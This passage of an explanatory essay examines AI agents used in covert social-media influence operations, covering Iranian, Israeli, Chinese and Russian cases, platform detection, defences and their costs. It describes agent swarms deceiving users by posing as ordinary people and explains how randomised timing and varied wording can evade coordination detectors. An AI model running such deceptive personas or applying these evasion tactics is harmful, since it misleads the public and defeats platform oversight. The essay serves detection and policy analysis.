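Iranian agents posed as ordinary Americans and attracted nearly 80,000 followers, according to the *Times* article. This was probably a network that Meta had already removed. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) describes 35 Facebook and Instagram accounts with about 79,400 followers, whose operators posed as activists and students in American cities. Meta said the operators had used AI to make some of the content, including memes, but did not say that agents ran the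 accounts, so that claim still depends on what the officials said.

The Israeli case is better documented because the company has admitted using a language model. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm, ran accounts that commented on Israel's coming election, some for Benjamin Netanyahu and some against. Its co-founder told the *Times* that it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but that only about 1,000 worked. He called the project defensive research and denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026).

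In August, X announced a much larger discovery, a "bot farm" of about 200,000 accounts that it suspected were Chinese. About 200 of them had posted against AI data centres in the United States, for example with cartoons of data centre operators getting rich while households paid. As TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026) points out, X gave no details of the operators, their ties to China or what the other accounts were doing. X also did not disclose how it had found the accounts or whether a language model had written their posts.

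OpenAI had reported a similar operation in June. It banned a group of users, probably Chinese, who prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese for English posts criticising data centres. In that case the use of a language model is certain, because OpenAI could see the prompts. Nobody has shown that the same people ran the accounts on X.

### What platforms can see

Researchers outside a platform usually have only public data, while the platform also has its own logs. *Social diffusion sources can escape detection*, a study of how people can hide that they started a rumour, notes that a user may deceive outside observers but cannot hide activity from administrators who hold the logs. Platforms can also normally record the network address and device behind each login, and the payment details of anyone who buys advertising or a subscription. These records can link accounts that have nothing in common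 in public, such as fifty accounts that all log in from one phone.

Better writing does not hide that phone. In its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), Meta says it designs its detection around behaviour and technical indicators so that it works however convincing the generated text is. Meta is assessing its own defences here and gives no figure for recall. It also says it has not yet seen agents deployed "extensively at scale" and expects the defenders' advantage to be temporary.

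Operators also try to disguise the technical evidence. The Iranian network sent all its traffic through intermediary servers in the United States and Canada, and Meta still found it. Other operators can buy accounts that already have a history. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that somebody had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to keep until they were older. Age is one of the traits that may have made the fox8 accounts look human.

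Knowing whether a model wrote the posts does little to help a platform decide what to remove. Meta told Axios that it finds AI-generated content in virtually every influence network it disrupts, but many ordinary users post such content too. Meta's rules against covert influence operations focus on deception and coordination, regardless of what the accounts post.

### Can coordination survive better bots?

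Some coordination is visible in public data, as it was with fox8. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022), a study of campaigns that pose as grassroots movements, found similar patterns in every campaign it examined. It attributes them to the need to spread a common message and to the people hired to do so, who don't personally care about the cause and so put little effort into making each fake account distinctive.

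Language models weaken the second reason. The study covered campaigns that predate LLM-powered accounts, when a person had to spend time creating each convincing persona. An operator can now use a model to generate a thousand distinct personas with little work, but those accounts still have to push the operator's message.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that the remaining signals could fade as well. They describe "swarms" of agents that keep persistent identities, pursue a shared goal and react to other users while varying their tone and content. If the agents also vary when they post, they can evade detectors that look for synchrony. Operators could train them to imitate the statistical patterns of a real grassroots movement. This is a projection, and the paper does not measure how much worse any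 detector would perform.

Menczer, one of the paper's co-authors, is somewhat more hopeful. He wrote in Stuff in February 2026 that agents may look different from one another, but their shared objectives often produce unnatural patterns in their timing, their movement through the network and how their narratives develop. His article gives no detection rates either.

Suppose 10,000 people are discussing an election, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of posting a particular link in a particular hour. They form about 50 million pairs, so about 50 pairs will post the link together by chance. The expected number of pairs that post two such links together by chance is only 0.00005. If 100 bots all post both links at the set times, they form 4,950 matching pairs and are easy to find.

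If each bot posts each link with a probability of one in 10, the expected number of matching pairs falls to about 0.5. This mostly hides the botnet, but each link gets 10 posts instead of 100. To restore the original volume, the operator needs 1,000 bots, which would produce about 50 matching pairs, again far above chance.

Random variation therefore has a drawback, at least while the detector has something specific to count, such as shared links or hashtags. When agents make the same argument in different words and share neither, the detector has only a vague similarity of opinion to go on. Real people also react to the same news at the same time, which produces more innocent matches and makes bots harder to pick out.

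### Pooling text scores across a campaign

If agents stop sharing links, a detector could look for clusters of generated text. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, had GPT write artificial messages, placed them in streams of real posts and compared several text detectors. The best was based on RoBERTa, an older language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The method then pools the detector's scores by user, time and topic, because a single post that looks generated is little evidence of a campaign, but a burst of them on one new topic may be one.

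The method recovered clear patterns on synthetic campaigns. Those campaigns were a favourable test because the researcher knew where they were and GPT had written them. Text detectors lose much of their accuracy on the output of a privately fine-tuned model, and pooling scores can't recover a signal that the individual scores lack.

The method also found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in posts about the 2024 US presidential election. Here there was no answer key. Let *p* be the true share of generated posts, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. The share of posts that it flags is then

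*q* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose a detector flags 70% of generated posts (*r*) and 5% of human-written posts (*f*). If the share of all posts it flags (*q*) rises from 6% to 8%, the estimated share of generated posts triples, from 1.5% to 4.6%. But if *f* has also risen to 7%, because people have changed the subject or the way they write, the true share has barely changed. Even a real increase could come from ordinary users who polish their posts with ChatGPT, and if many of them discuss one event on the same day, they will look rather like a campaign.

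### Defences and their costs

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to continuously monitor live traffic for coordination, with public audits. This would mainly harm genuine movements, because they also produce sudden bursts of similar posts. Platforms also have a financial reason to hold back, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Schroeder and colleagues therefore consider legal mandates, but warn that governments could use them to punish selected platforms.

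A platform could also ask for proof that a person controls an account before it recommends the account's posts widely. Checking only at sign-up would not have been enough against IntelEye, which bought its accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest cryptographic credentials, repeated verification and small fees. A $1 fee per account would have cost the bot farm on X about $200,000 but the Iranian network only $35, so fees mainly deter bulk operations. Identity checks also exclude some real people, because millions of internet users have no identity documents. Biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. Systems that confirm someone is a person without revealing a name would reduce the risk to anonymity, though criminals could still hijack verified accounts.

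Menczer wants AI companies and platforms to adopt watermarks more aggressively. Watermarks would help with models that a company hosts, but the groups in the *Times* investigation used open models, and an operator can remove the watermark from those. If watermarks became common, readers might also assume that unmarked text was written by a person, which would help the operators who remove them.

AI companies can ban operators from their own services. In October 2026 OpenAI shut down a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to support fake journalists and a supposed think tank, as Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026), the Iranian operation planted articles and posted comments in bulk. A bot detector would not analyze the articles, but the AI company can see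 the requests for them. The drawback is that the company has to monitor what its customers write. An operator who loses access can also switch to an open model on private hardware, which no company can shut down, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the *Times*.

Menczer considers giving outside researchers access to data the first step, though it would not stop a campaign directly. Researchers have lost access to the data they used to find fox8, Botometer returns only archived scores, and nobody outside X can check its count of 200,000 bots. Wider access puts users' privacy at risk, so Schroeder and colleagues propose secure environments in which approved researchers can work with limited data. Meta publishes technical indicators from networks it has removed, but researchers can't use these to see what it missed.

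None of these measures is likely to end an operation for good. Meta reports that after years of removals, the people behind Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, have kept their high-volume advertising operation going and added several smaller campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues accept this and aim only to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover.

### People wrongly flagged

Trokhymovych and colleagues say that platforms should not use their detectors for automated bans, even though the best of them did very well on fox8. The detectors can mistake real people for bots, so a person should review each case before any punishment. X has not published an error rate, but if it had been wrong about 1% of its 200,000 accounts, it would have flagged about 2,000 innocent ones.

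Human review helps only if the reviewer has better evidence than the posts. Dawkins and colleagues found that readers were barely better than chance at recognising a fine-tuned model's tweets. A reviewer can judge much better with login records and connections to other accounts, or with a response from the user. Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordination and to provide a way to handle false positives. In doubtful cases, an identity check or a limit on recommendations does less damage than a ban.

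Suspicion of bots can harm people even when no detector flags them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations can become a weapon for discrediting real users. X described the argument over data centres as a legitimate debate, but according to a TechRadar headline, Republicans asked the FBI to investigate opposition to data centres as a Chinese "psyop". Nobody can tell from the 200 accounts in X's announcement whether the other opponents are sincere.

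### Do these campaigns change opinions?

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but questions whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Propagandists clearly find the tools useful. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. This makes their work easier, but not necessarily more persuasive.

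The best-known older case gives reason to doubt that influence operations work. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 US election. Schroeder and colleagues cite research which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency may also have wanted to spread distrust, and that its human staff could not work at the speed or scale of AI agents.

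Reach was also modest in most of the recent cases. *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* (Bernhard, 2026) found that Matryoshka, a Russian bot campaign aimed at German state elections, reached hardly anyone with its fake news reports. IntelEye's co-founder said its agents had little success boosting engagement. The Iranian network did better, with 79,400 followers and what Meta called "meaningful but limited" engagement. However, those followers may simply have enjoyed the memes, and the network's approaches to politicians and news outlets all failed.

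Some evidence supports the opposite view. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs. Menczer and colleagues simulated a social network and found that infiltrating a community was by far the most effective tactic, because bots inside it can create a false impression of agreement. But a volunteer in a laboratory pays more attention than someone scrolling past a reply, and simulated users change their minds according to rules the researchers wrote.

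The known campaigns are the ones somebody caught, so more careful operators may be doing better. But evading a detector is not evidence of influence. Botometer missed almost all the fox8 bots, yet they had only 74 followers on average.
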